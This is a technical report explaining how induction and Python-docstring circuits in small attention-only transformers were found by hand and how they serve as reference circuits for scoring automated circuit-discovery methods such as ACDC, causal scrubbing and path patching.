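# Docstring and induction circuits in small attention-only transformers as reference cases for circuit-finding methods

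## What is a reference circuit, and why take one from a small attention-only model?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside such a network, which computation produces a given prediction. They often present their findings as circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, and of the connections between them, that is said to produce a particular behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that occurred earlier in the text.

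Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of expert work, so researchers have written algorithms that search for circuits automatically. To test an algorithm, they run it on a model in which people have already found a circuit by hand, and compare the result with that circuit, which is called the reference circuit. Two reference circuits come from very small transformers. A two-layer model has a circuit for induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, and a four-layer model has one for completing argument names in docstrings, the documentation text inside Python functions. Both models are attention-only, meaning they lack the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), that alternate with attention in an ordinary transformer.

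### Inside an attention-only transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, by looking it up in an embedding matrix. Each position in the text keeps its own vector, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at a position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

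Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head performs two operations that can be studied separately. The query-key part determines how much weight the head gives each earlier position, and the output-value part determines what it copies from there.

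Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K \, x_j$$

(Working implementations also divide the score by a constant.) A softmax over the scores gives the attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one for each position $i$:

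$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The head then applies two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to the vectors at the source positions, and adds the weighted total to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ depend only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the copied content depends only on $W_V$ and $W_O$. A head "attends" to a position when $A_{ij}$ is large there.

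Because every head adds its output to the same stream, the logits of an attention-only model come out as a sum. Take a model with one layer, and write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. Then

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E \, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E \, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. Each other term is a path from one earlier token through one head. A second layer adds paths through two heads in succession. If a model has eight heads per layer, a path has nine options at each layer, because it can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer. That makes 9 × 9 = 81 routes through two layers and 9⁴ = 6,561 through four.

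This accounting doesn't work for an MLP block, which adds up all the contributions at a position and then applies a non-linear function to the total. In general, the result can't be divided cleanly among those contributions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out partly for this reason. They reported much less success in understanding MLP layers than attention layers, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

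Even without MLPs, the logits are a linear function of the tokens only if one runs the model once, records the attention patterns, and holds them fixed. This is because the attention weights are non-linear functions of the text, and in a second layer they depend on what the first layer added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues also ignored layer normalization, which rescales the vector before it enters a layer. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) studies induction in a two-layer model that does have layer normalization, so there one must hold the scaling factors fixed as well.

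### The model as a graph

Because the stream is additive, the network can also be described as a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, any MLPs and the output. The input to each head is a sum of what earlier nodes wrote, so each summand can be treated as a separate edge, even between layers that are not adjacent. An edge into a head ends at its query, key or value input, because affecting where a head attends is quite different from supplying the information it copies. In this report, head 1.4 means head 4 in layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

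Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew such a graph for each model on which they tested ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time. Their graph of the two-layer induction model has 305 edges, and one can rebuild that number by counting:

- Each of the eight heads in layer 0 has three inputs, and only the embedding feeds them, which gives 24 edges.
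- Each of the eight heads in layer 1 has three inputs, and the embedding and all eight earlier heads feed each of them: 8 × 3 × 9 = 216.
- The output receives the embedding and all sixteen heads, 17 edges in all.
- The remaining 48 are internal links that join the three inputs of each head to the head itself.

A circuit here is a subset of the graph's 305 edges. Researchers choose how to draw the graph. They could use a coarser one that treats each head as a single node, without separate nodes for its inputs, or a finer one with a separate node for every token position. A circuit found in one graph may have no exact counterpart in another.

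### Patching and ablation on one prompt

Researchers test whether a node or an edge matters by intervening on it and observing the output. For example, the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* uses the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", where the likely next token is "Hart". A corrupted prompt keeps the form but changes the relevant information. Changing the surname gives "Her name was Alex Reed. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", where the likely next token is "Reed".

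In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every activation, meaning every intermediate vector. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of one head, with its stored counterpart. Finally, the researcher compares the output with that of an unmodified run on the original prompt. If "Hart" loses most of its lead, the activation carried information about the surname. If nothing changes, either the activation carried none or another part of the model made up for the loss.

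Patching a node affects everything downstream of it. Overwriting the output of head 0.0 sends the altered vector to all eight heads of layer 1 and to the final output. Patching an edge changes only what one component receives from another. For example, overwriting the edge from head 0.0 into the key input of head 1.5 can change where head 1.5 attends, while the other heads in layer 1 still receive the original signal.

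Ablation is the broader term for replacing an activation so that it no longer carries information about the input. The three common forms of replacement affect the example differently. Suppose a head attends from the second "Alex" to "Hart" and copies the surname into the prediction.

*Zero ablation* replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. This removes the push towards "Hart" and everything else the head was adding, including a constant amount that later layers may have come to depend on during training.

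*Mean ablation* replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts, such as many sentences of this form with different surnames. The average favours no particular surname, but it may still favour surnames over verbs.

*Resample ablation* replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. With the corrupted prompt above, the head stops promoting "Hart" and promotes "Reed" instead.

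The same head can therefore look more or less important depending on what replaces its activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes mean and resample ablation as more principled than zero ablation because both remove what varies across a set of prompts, leave what is constant, and keep activations closer to their usual range. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing an argument that an average, like a vector of zeros, can lie far from any activation the model would produce on real text.

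### Measuring what changed

The simplest measure of the right answer's lead is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If "Hart" has a logit of 15 and "Reed" has a logit of 12, the difference is 3. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, the model gives "Hart" about twenty times the probability of "Reed" (e³ ≈ 20). At a difference of zero the two are equally likely, and below zero the wrong answer is more likely. When there are several possible wrong answers, the researcher has to choose which one to compare against. The docstring work uses the wrong argument name with the highest logit.

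Logit difference ignores every token except the two in the comparison. KL divergence takes in the whole output. For the full model's probabilities $P$ and the altered model's probabilities $Q$, it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If only two tokens were possible, and ablation moved their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to an even split, the KL divergence would be about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). The measure needs no labels for right and wrong answers, which makes it easy to apply to any prediction task. It also penalises changes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, and it registers a circuit that does the task *better* than the full model as an error.

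Both measures can serve to test a whole circuit. The usual procedure is to run the model on the original prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and see how much of the behaviour survives. The closer the result comes to the full model, the higher the circuit's faithfulness. With logit difference one can state this as a percentage. In the formula that Miller and colleagues give, $M$ is the full model and $F$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated:

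$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100$$

The IOI circuit, found by hand in the larger model GPT-2 small, picks the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Conmy and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit against 4.11 for the full model, or 79%, and a KL divergence of 0.44. The percentage can exceed 100 if the parts of the model outside the circuit reduce the logit difference.

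### Why anyone needs an answer key

Suppose a search algorithm returns 30 of the 305 edges in the induction model. To judge such a result, Conmy and colleagues ask whether the algorithm has found the subgraph that carries out the computation and whether it has avoided parts that play no role in it. Neither question has a direct answer unless someone already knows what the computation is.

A high faithfulness score is only partial evidence that a circuit is correct. The entire model is perfectly faithful to itself, so the score is informative only when considered with the circuit's size. A small, faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If either of two heads suffices for the task, a circuit with one of them may score as well as a circuit with both, although the model uses both.

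Circuit-finding methods also risk finding circuits where none exist. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained model so that it could no longer perform induction, then used three search algorithms to look for subgraphs that reproduced the original model's predictions. All three did much worse than on the intact model, as they should, but two still had some success on the shuffled model, most clearly when zeros replaced the parts left out of the subgraph.

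An independent answer key would settle such cases, and one way to get one is to build the model from a known program. Conmy and colleagues used two tiny transformers that a compiler called tracr had produced from short programs, one for reversing a list and one for computing proportions. The mechanism in such a model is known because a person specified it. But the weights weren't learned through training, and an algorithm that works on tidy compiled weights may not work on learned ones.

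Another way is to train a very small model on a single artificial task, so that little else can happen inside it. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, did this with a simplified version of the IOI task and recommends the resulting models as a "controlled testbed". Toy models with known mechanisms are also still used to test newer kinds of method. For example, Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* reports that methods that break a model into pieces of its weights, rather than heads and edges, can recover known mechanisms in toy models.

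The induction and docstring circuits belong to a third group. Their models were trained on ordinary text, or text and code, and picked up the behaviour without being trained specifically for it. Researchers then worked out the mechanism by running patching experiments and looking at attention patterns. This is closer to the situation researchers face with the models they care about, which is why circuits found by hand are now used as answer keys. An algorithm is then scored on whether it correctly classifies each edge as inside or outside the reference circuit.

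A reference circuit is itself a research finding, which limits its use as an answer key. The mechanism was not specified in advance, and researchers reconstructed it with much the same interventions that the algorithms automate. Conmy and colleagues expect the hand-found circuits to include some superfluous edges and miss some important ones, and they describe their ground truth as "not 100% reliable". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted in the same year that the field had no agreed way to evaluate claims about which parts of a network matter. So when an algorithm and a reference circuit disagree about an edge, either may be wrong. A score against the reference circuit measures agreement with a careful human analysis, which is probably good evidence of correctness but does not guarantee it.

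### What small size buys

Small models help because people can check more of the analysis. The table compares the two attention-only models with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that is the source of two other widely used reference circuits.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | MLP blocks | Edges in the ACDC graph | Behaviour with a hand-found account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
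| Two-layer induction model | 2 | 8 | 16 | none | 305 | continuing a repeated sequence |
| Four-layer docstring model | 4 | 8 | 32 | none | 1,377 | next argument name in a Python docstring |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 32,923 | choosing a name (IOI); completing a year with a later one (Greater-Than) |

The two-layer model was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. According to the name of Nanda's repository, *Attn_Only_4L512W_C4_Code*, the four-layer model has a residual stream 512 numbers wide and was trained on code and on C4, another large collection of web text.

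The induction model has only 305 edges, so a researcher can ablate each one in turn and look at all the results. Testing every pair of edges, to catch parts that can substitute for one another, takes 46,360 combinations in the induction model, 947,376 in the docstring model and about 542 million in GPT-2 small. But even the induction model has more than 10⁹¹ possible circuits, which is too many to test. Every search algorithm therefore takes shortcuts, and a small model makes it easier to see where a shortcut went wrong.

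Sixteen heads are also few enough to inspect by eye. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the heads for their first hypothesis about induction by looking at the attention patterns. The model was small enough that they could then test the hypothesis on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 documents. Inspecting the 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way is possible but slower, and its MLPs have no attention patterns to inspect.

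Fast runs matter most for comparing algorithms, because each algorithm has settings that change its answer. In their induction experiment, Conmy and colleagues ran one of the three algorithms with 32 strengths of the penalty that keeps circuits small. They also repeated their comparisons with other replacement values and measures of success. On GPT-2 small, a single ACDC run took eight minutes on a high-end graphics processor when the graph treated each head as one unit. With separate query, key and value inputs, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

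However, these models lack some of what a method would have to handle in other models. Researchers traced the comparison of years in GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit to MLPs in the late layers. An attention-only model has no MLPs, so it cannot be used to test whether a method finds such components. Computing time can also limit the analysis even in a small model. Docstring prompts are long, and Conmy and colleagues gave each head a single set of nodes for the whole prompt instead of one for each token position, because the finer graph would have slowed their experiments significantly. As a result, their graph cannot distinguish two functions that head 1.4 performs at different positions in the prompt.

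## How does a two-layer model carry out induction?

In induction, if the current token is A and B followed an earlier A, the model predicts B again. Conmy and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token should be "ley". The model needs no prior information about the Dursleys, because "ley" already follows "Durs" earlier in the text.

### From "Durs" to "ley"

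The tokenizer splits " Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the prompt ends with the second "urs". If we treat each first name as a single token, the prompt has eight tokens, and the mechanism has to attend from "urs" at position 8 to "ley" at position 4.

A head in layer 0, the previous-token head, prepares the ground. From every position it attends to the position just before and copies that token's information forward:

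| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vernon | none of use |
| 2 | D | comes after "Vernon" |
| 3 | urs | comes after "D" |
| 4 | ley | comes after "urs" |
| 5 | and | comes after "ley" |
| 6 | Petunia | comes after "and" |
| 7 | D | comes after "Petunia" |
| 8 | urs | comes after "D" |

The copy passes through the head's matrices, so it can occupy different directions in the residual stream from the token's embedding. Position 4 can then store separately that its token is "ley" and that "urs" came before it.

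A head in layer 1, called the induction head, forms its query at position 8 from the current token, "urs", and its keys from the information in the right-hand column. Only position 4 has a matching key, so most of the attention goes there. The head then copies the token at position 4, which raises the logit of "ley".

The same head works at every position. At position 7, the second " D", the query matches the key at position 3, so the head promotes "urs". At position 6, no key matches because "Petunia" has not appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues observed that when induction heads have no match, they attend by default to the first token of the text and contribute almost nothing.

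### Key composition

The induction head depends on the previous-token head through its key input. To see this in the formulas, write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $p$ for the previous-token head. If $p$ attends only to the position before, the residual stream after layer 0 is

$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + W_O^p W_V^p W_E\, t_{j-1} + \text{(outputs of the other heads)}$$

Suppose the query uses only the embedding of the current token, $W_E\, t_i$. Putting both into the attention score $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$ gives a sum, and one of its terms is

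$$t_i^T \; W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_O^p W_V^p W_E \; t_{j-1}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head. The six matrices in the middle multiply out to a single table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entries give the amount that a current token adds to the attention on a position, depending on which token came just before that position. For induction the largest entries have to lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The entry for "urs" and "urs" is what sends the attention to position 4.

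Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters another through the key. They write the term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$, where $\text{Id}$ leaves the query side in place, $A^{h_{-1}}$ shifts the key side by one token, and $W$ compares the two. Heads can also compose through the query or the value. Adhikari notes that in value composition, the two heads act like one "virtual" head.

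The simple account of induction uses only the term above, which is one of many in the score of a layer 1 head. In a model with eight heads per layer, the query side can draw on the embedding or on any of the eight layer 0 heads, and so can the key side. This gives 9 × 9 = 81 kinds of term, not counting those that involve position.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 4 can depend only on the token "ley" and its position, because no earlier layer has brought information about "urs" to that position. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason, that the token to be copied and the second occurrence of A initially share no information.

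A one-layer model can still imitate induction for familiar pairs of tokens. If "ley" often followed "urs" in the training data, a head can learn to attend from "urs" to any earlier "ley" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found many such heads. Some specialised in names that the tokenizer splits differently depending on whether a space comes first. For example, they attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". But these heads rely on a stored set of plausible pairs, so they can't predict the second token of a new pair.

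Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the limitation into a theorem. They define the size of a transformer as the number of heads $h$ times the embedding dimension $m$ times the bits of precision $p$, and prove that a one-layer model needs a size that grows at least in proportion to the input length $n$:

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

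Two layers with one head each suffice with a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof splits the input between two people. Alice knows a string of $k$ bits. Bob knows a position in the string and marks it by placing a question mark before the bit there. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that performs induction must output the marked bit. In a one-layer model, the output at the last position is a weighted average over all earlier positions. Alice can therefore reduce her part to one average and one total weight per head, and send those to Bob, who completes the calculation. The length of her message is proportional to $hmp$. Since she doesn't know which bit Bob needs, the message must encode all $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$.

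This bound is weak for the models at issue here. Elhage and colleagues typically used twelve heads of 64 dimensions, for an embedding dimension of 768, and a context of 2,048 tokens. The product $hm$ is then 9,216, well above the roughly 1,000 bits that Alice would have to send, so the theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer solution at that size. The evidence against one is mostly empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task.

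### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues supported their account largely by examining the weights of a two-layer model. To find out which heads interact, they computed a composition score for each pair of heads. For a layer 0 head $h_1$ and a layer 1 head $h_2$, the score for K-composition is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

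Here $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^T W_K$, $W_{OV}$ is $W_O W_V$, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. They subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape, and most pairs scored below that baseline. In their published diagram, the only significant composition was from a single layer 0 head, which mostly attended to the previous token, into the keys of several layer 1 heads.

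That diagram was wrong. According to a later correction, a software library had reordered the matrices in the product to save time. This kind of reordering preserves a product's eigenvalues but not its Frobenius norm. The faulty number happened to respond strongly to the relation between an induction head and its previous-token head, and to filter out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple picture was incomplete even for the model in which the researchers first described it.

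Composition scores show that heads interact but not what the interaction does, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to investigate. An eigenvector $v$ of a matrix $M$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ converts an attended token into its effect on the logits. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that some mixture of tokens, when the head attends to it, raises the logits of that same mixture, which is roughly copying. Positive eigenvalues of the matrix that compares the current token with earlier ones similarly indicate matching. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. When the researchers plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were for the two matrices, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both measures are high.

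The matching half of this result matters more than the copying half, because copying is common. In a one-layer model, ten of the twelve heads passed the copying test. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, which could make the matching result circular. They argue that it isn't, because a large interaction could as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues only summarize the matrix, so they don't guarantee that every token raises its own score. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the statistic as strong evidence but not proof.

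They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics learned in training can't predict the next token in such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also removed every path that passes through the value inputs of two successive heads, and the loss (the negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token) barely changed. This suggests that the token an induction head copies comes mainly from the embedding.

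This evidence makes a good case that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the heads' contribution the mechanism accounts for. Later accounts often don't address this question. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the two kinds of head "sufficient" for induction in a two-layer model.

### Scrubbing the simple story

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied induction quantitatively in a two-layer model that Conmy and colleagues later used under the name redwood_attn_2l. The researchers used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

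The method was causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes as treating a hypothesis as a claim about which activations one can resample without affecting behaviour. The researcher replaces every input that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with the corresponding input from an unrelated text, then checks whether the loss stays the same.

The post reporting *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measures the loss on text whose current token belongs to a list of tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. With the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 taken from unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. Each hypothesis gets a score for how much of that gap of 0.053 it recovers. If $L$ is the loss under a hypothesis,

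$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

In the simple account of an induction head, the query comes only from the current token's embedding, the value only from the embedding of the token it copies, and the key only from head 0.0 attending one position back. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together, and loosened them in stages.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
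|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add all layer 0 heads, with their average attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Run heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Restrict them again, treating 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in the query as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
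| Also allow for cases where head 0.0 looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple explanation recovers only about a third of the gap, for a loss of about 0.194. Redwood had asked some researchers who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right. In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), so the errors in query, key and value seem to compound more or less independently.

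The largest single gain came from layer 0 heads that attend to their own position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. During training, the induction heads could adapt to that copy as well as to the original embedding. Removing the copy then harms the query even though the original embedding is still there.

The next addition is a three-token window, which allows longer matches. In the Dursley example both "D" and "urs" recur, and a head that checks both can identify the repeat more reliably than one that checks only "urs". The window covers the current token and the two before it, and was the smallest the researchers tried that captured nearly all of the effect.

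Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the last " Democratic" in one text, for example, head 0.2 attended to all the instances of that word. In layer 0 this makes no difference to the output, because identical tokens have identical embeddings. But the average attention pattern over many texts is quite different, so the hypothesis that used averages wrongly damaged these heads. Running them without restriction fixed this but made the claim vaguer. The later version of the hypothesis treats them as if they attended only to their own position, and it reduces performance only slightly when applied to the query.

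Head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token, either. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head attends from "ve" to "I". The pattern also changes after "a" or "an", and on full stops and the word "to". A crude rule sorting positions into typical and atypical raised the total from 86% to 89%. The researchers describe this rule as clearly somewhat wrong and easy to improve.

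### A second test, by paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, tested the same three heads with path patching. The method treats each route from an input token to the output separately. It feeds the original text to the routes that are important under a hypothesis and a second text to the others.

The path patching score is stricter than the causal scrubbing one because it averages the absolute change in loss on each token, so an increase on one token can't cancel out a decrease on another. A hypothesis scores 0% if it does no better than cutting off both induction heads, which changes the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and 100% if it leaves the loss on every token unchanged. The two studies also use different sets of tokens, since path patching covered all of them. The order of the improvements can therefore be compared across the studies, but the levels should not be.

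| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: the simple story | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Positional: other layer 0 heads also carry the relevant token | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Long: queries and keys use a window of three tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Final: head 1.5 may also use the candidate token itself in its key | – | – | – | 73.5% |

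The initial version was slightly more permissive than Redwood's earlier one because it let head 0.0 use any preceding token. The positional version removed this allowance and instead let all eight layer 0 heads carry the immediately preceding token. The key score barely changed, which suggested that tokens further back mattered. Head 0.6 does attend to several recent tokens, and three was again the smallest window that worked well.

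Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens where the hypothesis still failed. The loss rose on repeated words such as "Newport", even where no preceding token indicated that they would recur. They propose that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, such as proper names, whatever the current token is. Adding the routes needed for this behavior raised the hypothesis's score from 55.2% to 73.5%.

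Parroting shows up most clearly in narrower sets of tokens. On tokens where induction is useful, the three-token hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect, with an error of 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907. It explained only about 46% when the next token was an uncommon one that had appeared before, for whatever reason, with an error of 0.777 against 1.444. The same heads therefore probably do other work that accounts for much of what the induction hypothesis misses.

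Training data may explain some of the untidiness. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a transformer on a synthetic task that requires only finding a match and copying what follows it. The roles separated cleanly, with previous-token heads in layer 0 and induction heads in layer 1. In web text, longer matches and repeated names also help predict the next token, so training encourages a model to use both. Two layers are also enough to match on more than one token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a construction that compares the last $k$ tokens using two heads in the first layer, one in the second, and MLP blocks.

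### An algorithm, three heads and an uncertain set of edges

Sanford and colleagues define the induction algorithm as outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. The trained model only approximates this, because it gives more weight to longer matches and sometimes copies without any match.

Heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 are fairly secure members of the circuit. Both Redwood studies identify them, though the studies come from the same organisation and both chose the heads by eye. There is no obvious cutoff for including more heads. Heads 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 all contribute something, and the better hypotheses use every head in layer 0.

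The edges are the least settled part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues drew a graph of 305 edges, not counting the internal links within heads. The simple account of induction uses eleven of them: three from the embedding into head 0.0, three into each induction head, and one from each induction head to the output. The refined hypotheses let all eight layer 0 heads feed the query, key and value of both induction heads. This raises the count to 80, which includes every edge on any route to the output through heads 1.5 and 1.6. These hypotheses are specific because of their claims about token positions and attention patterns, which a graph without positions cannot represent.

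Both tests also left the rest of the model, including the other six heads in layer 1, running normally on the original text, so neither showed whether those heads contribute to the same predictions. Even a high score would not rule out a redundant part that the hypothesis omits. Conmy and colleagues list induction separately from the tasks for which they had an end-to-end circuit.

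## How does the four-layer model pick the next argument name in a docstring?

The docstring task is one for which researchers have traced a whole route from the input words to the prediction. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) described the route in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, a post from a research training programme where they were supervised by Neel Nanda, who had trained the model. In one common docstring style, each argument of the function gets its own line, which begins with `:param` and the argument's name. The same names appear in the function's first line, usually in the same order, so the next one is easy to predict.

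### Choosing a task and a prompt

Heimersheim and Janiak searched a dataset of code for passages that the four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. Docstrings were the clearest case they found. The mechanism turned out to need only three heads in succession, although the gap between the two models suggests that the task needs four layers. In the discussion below the post, the three-layer model's failure was explained as a coincidence. Nanda added that he had trained the models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code, and that the smaller model may have lacked the data or the capacity to learn the task. A three-layer model with MLPs can do it.

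Suppose a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring already describes the first two. After the third `:param`, the model should predict `files`. It gets such prompts right about 75% of the time. The names are random words, so the model can't rely on having seen the function in training.

At least three algorithms would produce this answer:

- *Docstring induction.* Take the last name in the docstring, `size`, find it in the definition, and predict the name that follows it there.
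- *Line counting.* On the third `:param` line, predict the third argument.
- *Inhibition.* Consider every name in the definition, suppress those that have already occurred twice, and prefer the earliest of the rest. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses a similar kind of suppression.

Heimersheim and Janiak are quite certain that the model uses at least the first two to some degree, although either alone would be enough. In a brief check, the line counting seemed less robust and less general. They did not investigate why the model has both.

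To isolate docstring induction, they added arguments to the definition that the docstring doesn't describe. A prompt of this kind looks like this:

```python
def run(self, path, index, load, size, files, last):
    """make a short summary

    :param load: window control
    :param size: market value
    :param
```

The three algorithms now give different answers. Line counting gives `load`, if `self` doesn't count as an argument. Inhibition gives `path`, the earliest name that the docstring hasn't mentioned. Only docstring induction gives `files`.

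The model chooses `files` in 56% of such cases, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six names. The drop from 75% may be partly because the model can no longer use line counting. Heimersheim and Janiak also point out that the prompt is strange and its answer less clear, since few programmers would start a docstring with the third argument.

The mean logit difference between the right name and the strongest wrong name is 0.5, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 (e^0.5) in favour of the right name. This lead is small, but the test is strict because the researchers picked the strongest wrong name afresh for every measurement and included names that occur only in the corrupted versions of the prompt. A model that guessed at random would score well below zero, because one random logit is usually lower than the highest of several others.

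Some secondary descriptions of this work are unreliable. For example, *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the docstring circuit against a list of validity criteria, wrongly places the circuit in GPT-2 small. The extra arguments distinguish tracking the names from copying by position, where the third line gets the third argument, but the page's main criticism is that the tested prompts can't do this.

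### Three corruptions

The experiments used 50 prompts of this form, each with its own random names. Heimersheim and Janiak call the three important names A, B and C, which are `load`, `size` and `files` in the example. Their corrupted prompts leave the frame of the function and docstring alone and change only names:

- *Random answer* replaces C in the definition.
- *Random def* replaces A and B in the definition but keeps them in the docstring.
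- *Random doc* replaces A and B in the docstring but keeps them in the definition.

Because the frame stays the same, the experiments show how the model picks among the names, but not how it predicts a name rather than a bracket or a comma.

For each corruption, the researchers patched activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the original one. They first overwrote the residual stream at a single position between two layers to locate the relevant information at that stage. Then they overwrote the output of a single head at a single position to find which head had put the information there.

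The direction of the patch affects which heads one can find. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run reveals both heads when the right answer needs both, because corrupting either one hurts performance. If either head is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, and finding them requires patching original activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Janiak ran essentially all their experiments in both directions and published the plots that contained all the information.

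The random answer corruption removes only the identity of `files`. Overwriting the residual stream at `files` in the definition ruins the prediction when done before layer 0, and does almost as much damage before layers 1, 2 and 3. After layer 3, only overwriting the stream at the last `param` affects the prediction. Some head in layer 3 must therefore carry the answer directly from `files` to the end of the prompt.

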